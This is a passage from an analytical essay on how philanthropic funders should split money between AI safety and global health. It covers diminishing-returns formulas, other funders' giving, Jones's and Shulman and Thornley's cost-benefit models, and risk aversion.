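A small donor should therefore respond to news about AI only if it changes which cause is better, and should then move the whole gift. A large funder that already funds both causes should usually adjust its split a little whenever its estimates change.

### The share formulas

Let *x* be the amount that goes to long-termist work and *y* the amount that goes to near-term work. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt derived for problems of unknown difficulty, the next dollar is worth *a* ÷ *x* on one side and *b* ÷ *y* on the other. The weight *a* rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, to tractability and to the value at stake, and *b* reflects how much good the health programmes do. Setting the two values equal gives *x* ÷ *y* = *a* ÷ *b*, so:

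*long-termist share = a ÷ (a + b)*

Returns may diminish faster or more slowly than this. A more general assumption is that the next dollar is worth *a* ÷ *xᵏ* and *b* ÷ *yᵏ*, where *k* measures how steeply returns fall. Every doubling of spending then divides the value of the next dollar by 2ᵏ. The ratio of the two budgets becomes:

*x ÷ y = (a ÷ b)^(1/k)*

Logarithmic returns are the case where *k* is 1. If *k* is 0, returns are constant and the better cause takes everything.

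Suppose the funder thought a 50/50 split was right, and then the product of risk and tractability doubles. The last column below shows how much the funder wastes by keeping the old split, measured as the fraction of the budget that a funder with the right split could give up and still do as much good.

| How steeply returns fall | Value of the next dollar after spending doubles | New long-termist share | Budget wasted by staying at 50% |
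|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 25% of what it was | 59% | 3% |
| *k* = 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 67% | 6% |
| *k* = 0.5 | 71% | 80% | 10% |
| *k* = 0 (constant) | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The same news should shift the budget by nine percentage points or by fifty, depending on the returns curve. The size of the shift also depends on the starting split. With logarithmic returns, doubling the value per dollar of long-termist giving raises its share from 20% to 33%, but from 90% only to 95%.

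With logarithmic returns, ignoring the doubling costs a $1 billion funder about $55 million a year. Ignoring a rise in the estimated risk from 5% to 6% costs only about $4 million, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. This is another reason not to change the budget when a survey median moves by one percentage point, since the staff time and disruption to grantees could easily cost more than $4 million.

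A funder can infer the ratio of *a* to *b* from its current spending and its estimate of the next dollar's value on each side. If the running example's prices of $31 and $100 hold when the budget is evenly split, the next dollar spent on AI does 3.2 times as much good as the next dollar spent on the other side. With logarithmic returns, the right long-termist share is then 3.2 ÷ 4.2, or 76%. It would be 91% if *k* were 0.5 and 64% if *k* were 2.

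The formulas also turn a likelihood ratio into a share. The earlier warning sign, with its likelihood ratio of 3, raises a 1% risk by a factor of 2.9 but a 50% risk by only 1.5. If tractability stays the same and each funder previously thought an even split was right, the new long-termist shares are:

| Risk before the evidence | *k* = 2 | Logarithmic | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 75% | 90% |
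| 5% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 15% | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 69% |

The funder most worried about AI catastrophe moves the least money. For anyone starting at 15% or below, the shape of the curve affects the new share much more than the starting probability does, although people argue far more about the probability.

### Which curve fits

The curve depends on how many opportunities are only slightly worse than the ones a funder already supports. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that returns take exactly the form above if opportunities follow a power law, meaning that each time a funder halves its standard, the amount it can spend on opportunities that meet the standard grows by a fixed factor. That factor is 2^(1/k), and the ratio of the budgets should change by the same factor when one side becomes twice as valuable.

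A funder can therefore estimate *k* by asking its grantmakers how much more they could spend if it accepted grants half as good. If they could spend twice as much, returns are logarithmic. If they could spend only 40% more, *k* is about 2.

The best evidence comes from global health. In 2021, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's opportunities with a *k* of 0.375, meaning that doubling the funds cuts the value of the next dollar by 23%. Events in 2026 allow a rough check. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its contribution for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. If other donors give about $307 million, as they did in 2024, GiveWell's funds will rise by a factor of 2.7, and a *k* of 0.375 implies that the value of the next dollar will fall by 31%. GiveWell had already lowered its bar by 25% earlier in the year, from 8 to 6 times the value of cash transfers. If it now lowers the bar to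 4.5, which is Coefficient Giving's estimate of its own bar in GiveWell's units, the total fall will be 44%. Falls of 25% to 44% imply a *k* between about 0.3 and 0.6. The check is only rough because both organisations set their bars partly by the money they expect in later years.

Returns to research and advocacy probably diminish more steeply. Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default for this work because it depends more on people than on goods such as bednets. In comments on *Pareto-distributed opportunities*, Cotton-Barratt still leaned toward logarithmic returns for research breakthroughs. But he thought the curve might be flatter for research funding, since a funder who advertises money will find plenty of mediocre research to spend it on.

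The record of AI safety funding doesn't settle the question. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to a projected $1 billion or more in 2026, and that it was still finding many opportunities it was excited about. On a fixed logarithmic curve, a sixfold increase would have cut the value of the next dollar to a sixth. But the curve probably shifted, because better AI models and more researchers created new projects over the same period. The organisation also turned down good proposals so that it could concentrate on its most important projects, so it still had worthwhile work left to fund but considered some projects more valuable than others.

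The funder could reasonably assume logarithmic returns for AI safety and a *k* of 0.375 for health. If the funder starts from an even split, doubling the value of AI safety raises the long-termist share to 76%, compared with 67% if both curves are logarithmic and 86% if both are as flat as GiveWell's.

When the curves differ, the right share also depends on the size of the budget. If the funder's budget doubles to $2 billion and nothing else changes, the long-termist share should fall from 50% to 36%, because value per dollar falls more slowly in health as spending grows. Long-termist spending still rises, from $500 million to about $710 million. Open Philanthropy made the same argument for directing a larger share of a growing budget to GiveWell. A funder's long-termist share can therefore fall even if the funder is as worried about AI as before.

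Flat curves also make the share more sensitive to mistakes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the organisation revised how it converts GiveWell's units into its own, which made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. With a *k* of 0.375 on both sides, an error of that size would move the computed split from 50/50 to 73/27. The two organisations disagreed by this much even though they share many methods and both work on global health. Estimates for AI safety are much less certain, so a funder should not treat a computed share of 73% as meaningfully different from 65%.

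Few funders could reach the computed share within a year. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, estimated that promises made to programme staff in earlier years determined about 75% of their organisation's internal health and wellbeing spending for 2024. If the same were true of the hypothetical funder's whole budget, its long-termist share could move by at most 25 percentage points in the first year. A shortage of grantmakers can limit the share further. If staff can find good long-termist grants for only $300 million, the share can't exceed 30%.

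### Other funders

Diminishing returns depend on everyone's spending, so the funder should first work out the right split for the whole pool of money and then fill the gap that others leave:

*own long-termist giving = right share × total pool − long-termist giving by others*

Suppose the pool is $4 billion, of which our funder controls $1 billion. The other funders give 40% of their $3 billion, or $1.2 billion, to long-termist work. If our funder thinks half the pool should go there, it should give $800 million to bring the total to $2 billion. That is 80% of its own budget, although it believes the right share for the whole pool is 50%.

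Now suppose that news about AI raises the right overall share to 60%, or $2.4 billion.

| How others respond | Long-termist giving by others | Amount still missing | Our funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at 40% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 100% |
| They move to 55% | $1.65 billion | $0.75 billion | 75% |
| They move to 60% | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% |
| They move to 70% | $2.1 billion | $0.3 billion | 30% |

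If the others move to 55%, our funder's share should fall from 80% to 75%, even though AI safety has become more valuable. Our funder should raise its share only if the others end up below about 53%.

Because our funder holds a quarter of the pool, each percentage point in the right overall share changes its own share by four points, and each point in the others' share changes it by three in the opposite direction. If the right overall share was really 45% to begin with, our funder should have given 60% to long-termist work, not 80%. It therefore needs to know the others' plans almost as precisely as its own view of AI.

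The others may also react to our funder. Suppose they want 40% of the whole pool, or $1.6 billion, to go to long-termist work. When our funder gives $800 million, they cut their own long-termist giving to $800 million. Our funder responds by putting in its full $1 billion, and the others cut again, to $600 million. The total is still $1.6 billion, the amount the others wanted. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Gifts earmarked for one purpose change the make-up of a shared budget only if they exceed what the budget would have devoted to that purpose anyway.

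Real funders respond to each other's giving, but they do not offset it so exactly. Coefficient Giving had expected GiveWell to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024. GiveWell raised only $307 million, which left it with better unfunded opportunities. This was one reason for Coefficient Giving's larger contribution in 2026, though Coefficient Giving gave more weight to the change in units.

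A funder's returns can also diminish more slowly when other donors support the same field. If others provide three-quarters of the field's money, a funder that doubles its contribution raises the total by only a quarter. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar then falls by 20%, compared with 50% if the funder were alone. Berger and Oehlsen give this as one reason why their support for GiveWell should respond more strongly to changes in their bar than their other health grants do. GiveWell's other donors would fund its best programmes anyway.

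Other funders' giving to AI safety is growing quickly. The four funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $490 million in 2025. The $1.7 billion expected for 2026 is about 3.5 times that, though some money may be counted twice. If the value of total giving follows a fixed logarithmic curve, the next dollar in 2026 would be worth 29% of what it was in 2025, or 58% if the product of risk and tractability also doubled. In that case, a funder that raised its estimate of AI risk but overlooked the growth in other funders' giving would increase the share of its budget going to AI safety when it should reduce it.

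This growth may be partly a response to the same news, because AI systems that improve faster than expected can raise both the danger from AI and the value of AI companies, whose founders and staff are among the likely donors. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the news site TNW. Paying out a tenth of that would provide $37 billion a year. Only part would go to AI safety, and a fall in share prices could remove much of the money.

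Spending on that scale would also reduce the returns to near-term giving. Open Philanthropy calculated in 2021 that $20 billion to $35 billion a year would prevent every death under the age of five if GiveWell's cost per life saved held at any scale. That cost would plainly rise, so the slow decline in returns measured at a few hundred million dollars a year must become steeper well before spending reaches $20 billion.

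A new funder may still find better AI grants than these totals suggest. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the next AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, its main funder. Good Ventures is not well placed to support some organisations. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, confirmed that money from other funders is scarcer than money from Good Ventures.

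If our funder had assumed that its AI grants were only as good as Good Ventures' next dollar and had chosen an even split, a multiple of 2 to 5 would raise its long-termist share to 67–83% with logarithmic returns. But Coefficient Giving claims this multiple while recruiting donors, and the advantage should shrink as other independent funders arrive.

### The choice under other starting beliefs

The formulas so far have mostly assumed a funder that already thought an even split was right. To show how much the result depends on a funder's starting beliefs, the table below recalculates the running example with risks of 0.5%, 5% and 30%, and with $1 billion removing 0.02%, 0.2% or 2% of the risk. Each cell gives the cost per life-year and, in brackets, the long-termist share, assuming that this cost holds at an even split, that health spending buys a life-year for $100, and that returns are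 logarithmic.

| Probability of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 0.02% of the risk | Removes 0.2% | Removes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3,125 (3%) | $313 (24%) | $31 (76%) |
| 5% | $313 (24%) | $31 (76%) | $3.13 (97%) |
| 30% | $52 (66%) | $5.21 (95%) | $0.52 (99%) |

The next dollar does more good in health than in AI safety in three of the nine cells, which are the left column at risks of 0.5% and 5% and the middle column at 0.5%. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.5% should still prefer AI safety if $1 billion removes 2% of that risk. At a risk of 30%, AI safety is better even with the lowest tractability in the table, but only by a factor of two.

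Ordinary news rarely moves a funder's cost estimate across the $100 line. The warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 reverses none of the nine choices, though it brings the two cells at $313 down to about $105 and $115, still just above the line. Equally strong evidence in the other direction reverses one, raising the cost at 30% risk and the lowest tractability from $52 to $125. A small donor with any of these starting beliefs would therefore almost never have reason to switch causes after one piece of news, but a large funder would have reason to adjust its share in nearly every cell. In the central cell, the warning sign raises the long-termist share from 76% to 90%.

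A funder that can't decide which cell it is in does the most expected good by averaging the value per dollar and then calculating the share, rather than averaging the shares. Suppose $1 billion for health reliably buys 10 million life-years, while the same money for AI safety is equally likely to buy 90 million or 1.1 million. The right shares for AI safety in the two cases are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%. But the funder has to choose one split without knowing which case is real. On average, AI safety buys about 46 million life-years, so the best share is 82%. Averaging the shares ignores how much more good the money does when AI safety works well.

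The gap is larger across the whole grid. If all nine cells are equally likely, their shares average 62%, but their average yield of 280 million life-years per $1 billion implies a share of 97%. The average cost is $430 per life-year, which would favour health, but the average yield implies a cost of only $3.57. As with basis points earlier, the average yield is the one to use.

One cell supplies 76% of that yield. In it, the risk is 30% and $1 billion removes 2% of that risk, or 60 basis points. Duffy thought reductions of 50 basis points or more per $1 billion were implausible for most projects. Averaging the other eight cells still gives a cost of $13 per life-year and a share of 88%, so the preference for AI safety doesn't depend only on the most extreme case.

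Giving the nine cells equal weight also assumes that risk and tractability are unrelated. If AI is dangerous because it is hard to control, the realistic cases lie on the diagonal from the bottom left of the table to the top right. With equal weight on those three, AI safety costs an average of $36 per life-year and the long-termist share is 73%, close to the running example.

In this version, learning that the risk is higher can lower the long-termist share. If the funder learns that it is in the dangerous case, its estimate of the risk rises from about 12% to 30%. But safety work achieves so little in that case that the expected yield of the funder's next $1 billion falls from 28 million life-years to 19 million, and the right long-termist share falls from 73% to 66%.

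## Whether the case needs future generations

AI safety beats global health in the running example, which counts only people now alive. If that result holds, AI safety is a near-term cause as well as a long-termist one, and a funder who gives no weight to future generations should still pay for it. The best-developed versions of this argument concern public spending, and they don't apply directly to a philanthropist, whose money could otherwise go to bednets.

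### Jones's model

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity. He claims only that people will give up a lot of income to avoid a small risk of death, not that 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning spending to reduce the risk from AI. The danger arrives once, after *T* years, and kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise:

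*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consumption before the danger arrives, *V* is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The model takes the development of AI as given. The risk depends on spending as follows:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)*

The risk is δ₀ with no spending. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

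Spending should rise until the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the expected value of the life it saves:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this first-order condition becomes:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is what remains at the chosen level of spending. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by their annual consumption. It is about 180 for an American whose life is valued at $10 million and who consumes $56,000 a year. These three terms closely resemble tractability, probability and the value at stake in the formula for good per dollar. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious figure for effectiveness and 1% a reasonable one for risk, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%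 of GDP.

For the full calculation, he assumes that a 1% risk arrives in ten years and that half of it can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million today but $7.5 million when the danger arrives, because someone who is 40 now will have 30 years left by then instead of 40. He gives future generations no weight except in the last row below.

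| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Double the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
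| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds one future generation, as large as the present population, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That triples the value at stake but doesn't quite double the spending.

### A problem with the cost

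These shares look too high, because the model appears to include the cost of only one year of spending but the benefit of ten. At baseline, a person gives up 15.8% of income every year for a decade, or about $134,000 with GDP of $85,000 per person. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the spending costs them far more than it gains them.

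The error seems to come from mismatched units. The risk function treats income as a ten-year total, but the value of life is a multiple of a single year's consumption, so life looks ten times more valuable relative to income than it should. Jones's informal argument avoids this mistake by valuing the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 and then spreading that sum over the years before the danger arrives.

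Counting the cost of spending in all ten years raises the break-even risk tenfold. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile in the published model if the risk is above about 0.24%, but in the corrected model only if it is above about 2.4%. In the corrected model, Jones's baseline risk of 1% justifies no spending. A 5% risk, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. His conclusion that living people should pay heavily for protection therefore holds if the risk is at the researchers' median, but not if it is the 1% he chose to be conservative.

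The problem also affects his simulations. He ran the model ten million times, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the fraction of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges.

| Simulation | Average best share of GDP | Runs where the best share is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
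| Modest concern for future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Living people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

As with a funder's budget, the average benefit of a dollar is a better guide than the average of the best shares. In the living-people simulation, the first dollar returns about 52 cents on average when every year's cost is included, or about $2.60 if the risk ranges up to 10%.

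Later versions of the paper don't seem to have changed the result. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is now a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its abstract still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, though it now puts the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The article repeated the 8% average and the result that a third of runs had no spending.

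### When more risk or better tools should change spending

Whatever units the model uses, the best level of spending is zero until the removable risk multiplied by effectiveness reaches a threshold, and then it rises steeply. Below the threshold, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the living-people simulation, under 2% of runs produce a best share that is above zero but below 1% of GDP. A small change in the estimated risk can therefore move the best level of spending from nothing to billions of dollars.

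The threshold depends on the shape of the risk function, though. Jones's curve is nearly straight at first, so the first billion dollars reduces risk barely more than the hundredth billion does. If returns are logarithmic instead, some spending is worthwhile at almost any level of risk. I suspect the returns to real AI safety work are closer to logarithmic, in which case spending nothing is right only if the work has no effect or does harm.

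Better tools can also reduce the best level of spending. In the published results, the best share to spend is 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would eliminate 50%, and 12.5% if it would eliminate 80%. In the 80% case, society removes 87% of the removable risk, compared with 67% at baseline, and spends less because it removes most of the risk sooner and has less left to remove.

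This differs from the share formula for a philanthropist, in which greater tractability always raises the long-termist share, because under logarithmic returns more spending always does some further good. A funder should expect to cut its AI budget on learning that the risk is more tractable only when the field is close to removing all the risk that money can remove, and few people think AI safety is near that point.

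Moving the danger from ten years away to five also raises the best annual share only slightly, from 15.8% to 16.9%. Total spending therefore almost halves, and more of the risk remains, because there is less time to spend the money and each year's spending has a limited effect.

### What other economists made of it

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a conference. In his slides (Lashkari, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*), he calls it "admirably bold" but questions most of its ingredients. He contrasts AI with Covid, which caused identifiable deaths that could be avoided at a fairly clear cost, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. He also suggests comparing AI with climate change. Climate trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete, yet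 he puts American spending on preventing climate change at only 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

Lashkari's most important doubt seems to be about how Jones's model treats safety. The model lets society buy safety while AI development continues unchanged, but Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If safety requires releasing useful systems more slowly, people lose benefits while they wait, and the model leaves out that loss. He also points out that information about the danger arrives over time. A society that can spend more if the danger starts to look greater needn't commit the full amount at the start, provided that later spending would still reduce the risk.

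Lashkari and the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, ask whether the value people place on avoiding extinction equals the total value of everyone's individual lives. Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that American spending of $3 billion, a generous figure, halved the risk of a devastating strike, which lowers each American's chance of death over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

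The low figure may not reflect what people want. In a survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters struggle to judge whether governments are spending enough to prevent improbable disasters, and that countries leave the work to one another because everyone benefits from it. Both problems are probably worse for AI, because the odds are more disputed and a country that restricts its own developers may lose business to others. Philanthropists should therefore not assume that governments will spend as much as their own rules for valuing life would justify.

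### The cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary test for American safety regulations to their $400 billion package instead of using Jones's model. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

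They expect the package to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the full cost at once and the benefit comes ten years later, discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic.

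The package's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, mostly for biosecurity, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If AI work removed a basis point of risk per $1 billion, as in the running example, that $10 billion alone would achieve the whole package's minimum risk reduction. The package's average cost of $2,000 per life-year is therefore weak evidence about whether its AI component is cost-effective.

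Shulman and Thornley care about future generations but think governments should not base policy on them. A government that treated the loss of future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They add that such a government would achieve little more than one using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass that analysis and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Halving either chance cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but halving the other as well removes only 0.25 points more.

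The example is sound, but they don't estimate how quickly returns diminish for the whole package. If they are right, a philanthropist should consider what governments are about to fund. If a government funded every measure worth its cost to citizens, long-termist donors would have much less to do, and the philanthropist's best response might be to give more to health.

They make an exception for what they call pure longtermist goods, which barely help living people but improve humanity's prospects. The main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation. They argue that governments should fund these goods to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

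### Alexander and Lifland on the best use of a donation

If living people have enough reason to prevent catastrophe, advocates may not need to mention future people. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argued that long-termism rarely changes what donors should do. Most of the danger that long-termists worry about lies within this century, so it threatens readers and everyone they know. Interesting people in their own survival is easier than first persuading them that people in the year 30,000 matter equally. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* agrees that reducing existential risk seems important even without any ambitious philosophy.

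Alexander does give cases where the philosophies differ. Long-termists might pay for a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds for centuries, or for gradual improvements in society's values. They would also prefer a 1% chance of preventing a war that kills ten billion people to lifting a billion people out of poverty, even if someone who counted only people alive today would value the two equally. But he doubts that donors face such choices. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth as much as saving about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million through the best health charities, and he thinks $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

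Eli Lifland replied in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that this last claim isn't obvious. Alexander's figures amount to $3 billion per basis point, only three times the high end of what some long-termists were then prepared to pay. Estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Lifland also found it suspicious that people who care about the distant future and people who ignore it would choose the same cause. Most of the articles he reviewed never compared AI safety with the best alternative use of the money.

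That alternative may be animal welfare rather than global health. Lifland's rough estimate for animal welfare is $450 for the equivalent of a human life, a tenth of the cost of GiveWell's programmes and close to his $375 for AI. At the running example's $1,250, AI safety would cost nearly three times as much as animal welfare. Lifland calls the animal welfare estimate especially rough, and it depends heavily on how much an animal's experience matters compared with a person's. But a funder who wants to show that AI safety wins on near-term grounds has to compare it with the best near-term option the funder accepts, which for some is improving the welfare of chickens.

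In the comments, Alexander conceded part of the point. He said his own view rests on human extinction being "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". This modest concern for the future may be enough to make existential risk the top priority. One commenter thought that doing so probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, which is far less than strict long-termists value them.

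The near-term case for AI safety, which counts only living people, also assumes that small benefits to many people add up. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* examines contractualism, a moral theory on which we compare individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding them together. A basis point of risk reduction raises each living person's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, while a bednet can give a particular child a much larger benefit. On this theory, the child's claim is stronger no matter how many people share the smaller one.

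### What living people could gain from AI

Living people may have more at stake than their normal lifespans. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then have about 1,400 years left to live on average, instead of 40. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to each life, that chance would have to be below a third.

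Jones reached a less extreme result in an earlier model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People with a fairly high tolerance for risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, the more cautious people would accept about 25%, because they care little whether they die from AI or from cancer.

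Safety research still makes the gamble better for everyone, but these results count against long delays. In Bostrom's model, people keep dying during a delay, so the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. A funder concerned only with living people should therefore prefer work that makes AI safer without delaying it, and be warier of campaigns for a long pause than a long-termist would be.

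If people could live 1,400 years, health programmes would become more valuable as well as AI safety, because a child saved by a bednet could also live to benefit. The funder therefore shouldn't multiply the value of AI safety alone by 35. If everyone who survives until the transition gains equally, the funder should compare costs per life, which are about $1,250 for AI safety and, by Lifland's figure, $4,500 for global health. This gives AI safety an advantage of 3.6, close to the 3.2 in the running example.

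### Why a government's bar is not a donor's

Lifland objects to using the cost-benefit argument as a guide for donors. A government regulator that values a life at $10 million bases that figure on how much income citizens would give up for a little more safety, and fairly rich people would otherwise spend that money on their own consumption. A philanthropist has already decided to give the money away and could instead save someone else's life for a few thousand dollars.

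The table shows the most a payer should spend under each standard to remove one basis point of extinction risk. It ignores discounting and counts only living people. Removing one basis point saves 34,000 American lives in expectation, or 800,000 lives worldwide.

| Payer and standard | Value or cost per life | Lives counted | Most to pay per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, usual value of life | $10 million | American | $340 billion |
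| US government, value implied by asteroid spending | $750,000 | American | $26 billion |
| Philanthropist, $100 per life-year in health | $4,000 | Worldwide | $3.2 billion |
| Philanthropist, Lifland's animal welfare estimate | $450 | Worldwide | $360 million |

The government's limit is about a hundred times the health funder's, although the government counts only 4% of the people. The running example, at $1 billion per basis point, meets every standard except the last. The Shulman and Thornley package, at $40 billion per basis point, meets only the first. Jones's baseline assumes that money achieves far less. Spending a year's American GDP removes 25 basis points, at $1.2 trillion each, which exceeds even the government's limit. But the $100 billion a year that Jones calls straightforward to justify would need to remove only about 0.3 basis points a year to be worth it to Americans.

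These limits suggest who should pay for AI safety. If it costs less than $3.2 billion per basis point, it can compete on equal terms with health programmes for a philanthropist's near-term giving. Between $3.2 billion and $340 billion, governments should fund the work, and a philanthropist who counts only living people should fund advocacy for that spending instead. At the package's average price of $2,000 per life-year, each dollar of advocacy must add at least $20 of public spending to match the health programmes, even if the public money would otherwise have done no good. Above $340 billion, the case for funding AI safety depends on counting future generations or on several countries sharing the cost.

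A funder with separate budgets could pay for AI safety from its near-term budget, up to the $3.2 billion limit, and reserve long-termist money for work that living people wouldn't pay for, such as refuges. News that AI is more dangerous might then raise spending on AI safety without changing the long-termist share, because the extra money would come from health spending.

If the estimated risk fell from 5% to 1%, AI safety would cost $156 per life-year for living people, and the near-term budget should return to health. The long-termist budget might stay with AI safety or move to another threat to the long-run future. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill similarly thought any agreement between near-termists and long-termists was fragile, because it could disappear as the field received more money or the evidence changed. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined only because AI might soon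 kill them would have no reason to take up the next long-termist problem. Others might decide that AI's benefits to them outweighed the danger and try to speed up its development.

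## Risk aversion and distrust of small probabilities

AI safety can have a higher expected value than malaria nets and still look like a bad bet. If $1 billion removes one basis point of risk, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it prevents no catastrophe. The same money spent on nets would almost certainly save many children. Funders can prefer the nets for this reason without thinking that AI catastrophe is unlikely, because their concern is how little their money changes the risk. If the risk were 10% instead of 5%, and the money removed the same share of it, their odds of preventing a catastrophe would only improve from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

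### Pascal's mugging and collective efforts

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a 99% chance of saving 10 people with a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, and choosing it may seem reasonable. But a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people also has an expected value of 12 lives. If we choose by expected value, a large enough benefit can make up for any probability above zero, so tiny chances of vast benefits can outweigh all other considerations, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

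The best-known example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger says he can work magic and will repay you tomorrow with unimaginable riches if you hand over your wallet now. You hardly believe him, but he can always promise more, and at some point handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* treats this as a reason to consider decision rules other than maximizing expected value.

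A large AI safety programme has a much higher chance of success than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. According to the newsletter Future Matters, Gregory Lewis notes that society takes chances as small as one in a million seriously in aviation safety and asteroid defence. At one basis point of risk reduction per $1 billion, a $10 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Lewis's comparison therefore applies to large funders but not to small donors, since a $5,000 gift has a chance of about one in two billion.

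The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even smaller probabilities should count if they have a firm basis in evidence. His example is the chance of casting the decisive vote in an election, which becomes arbitrarily small as the electorate grows. Small effects also add up. If 100 funders each remove one basis point of risk, together they remove a percentage point. A funder who ignored every chance below one in a million would reject a thousand separate $1 million grants but accept a single $1 billion grant for the same work.

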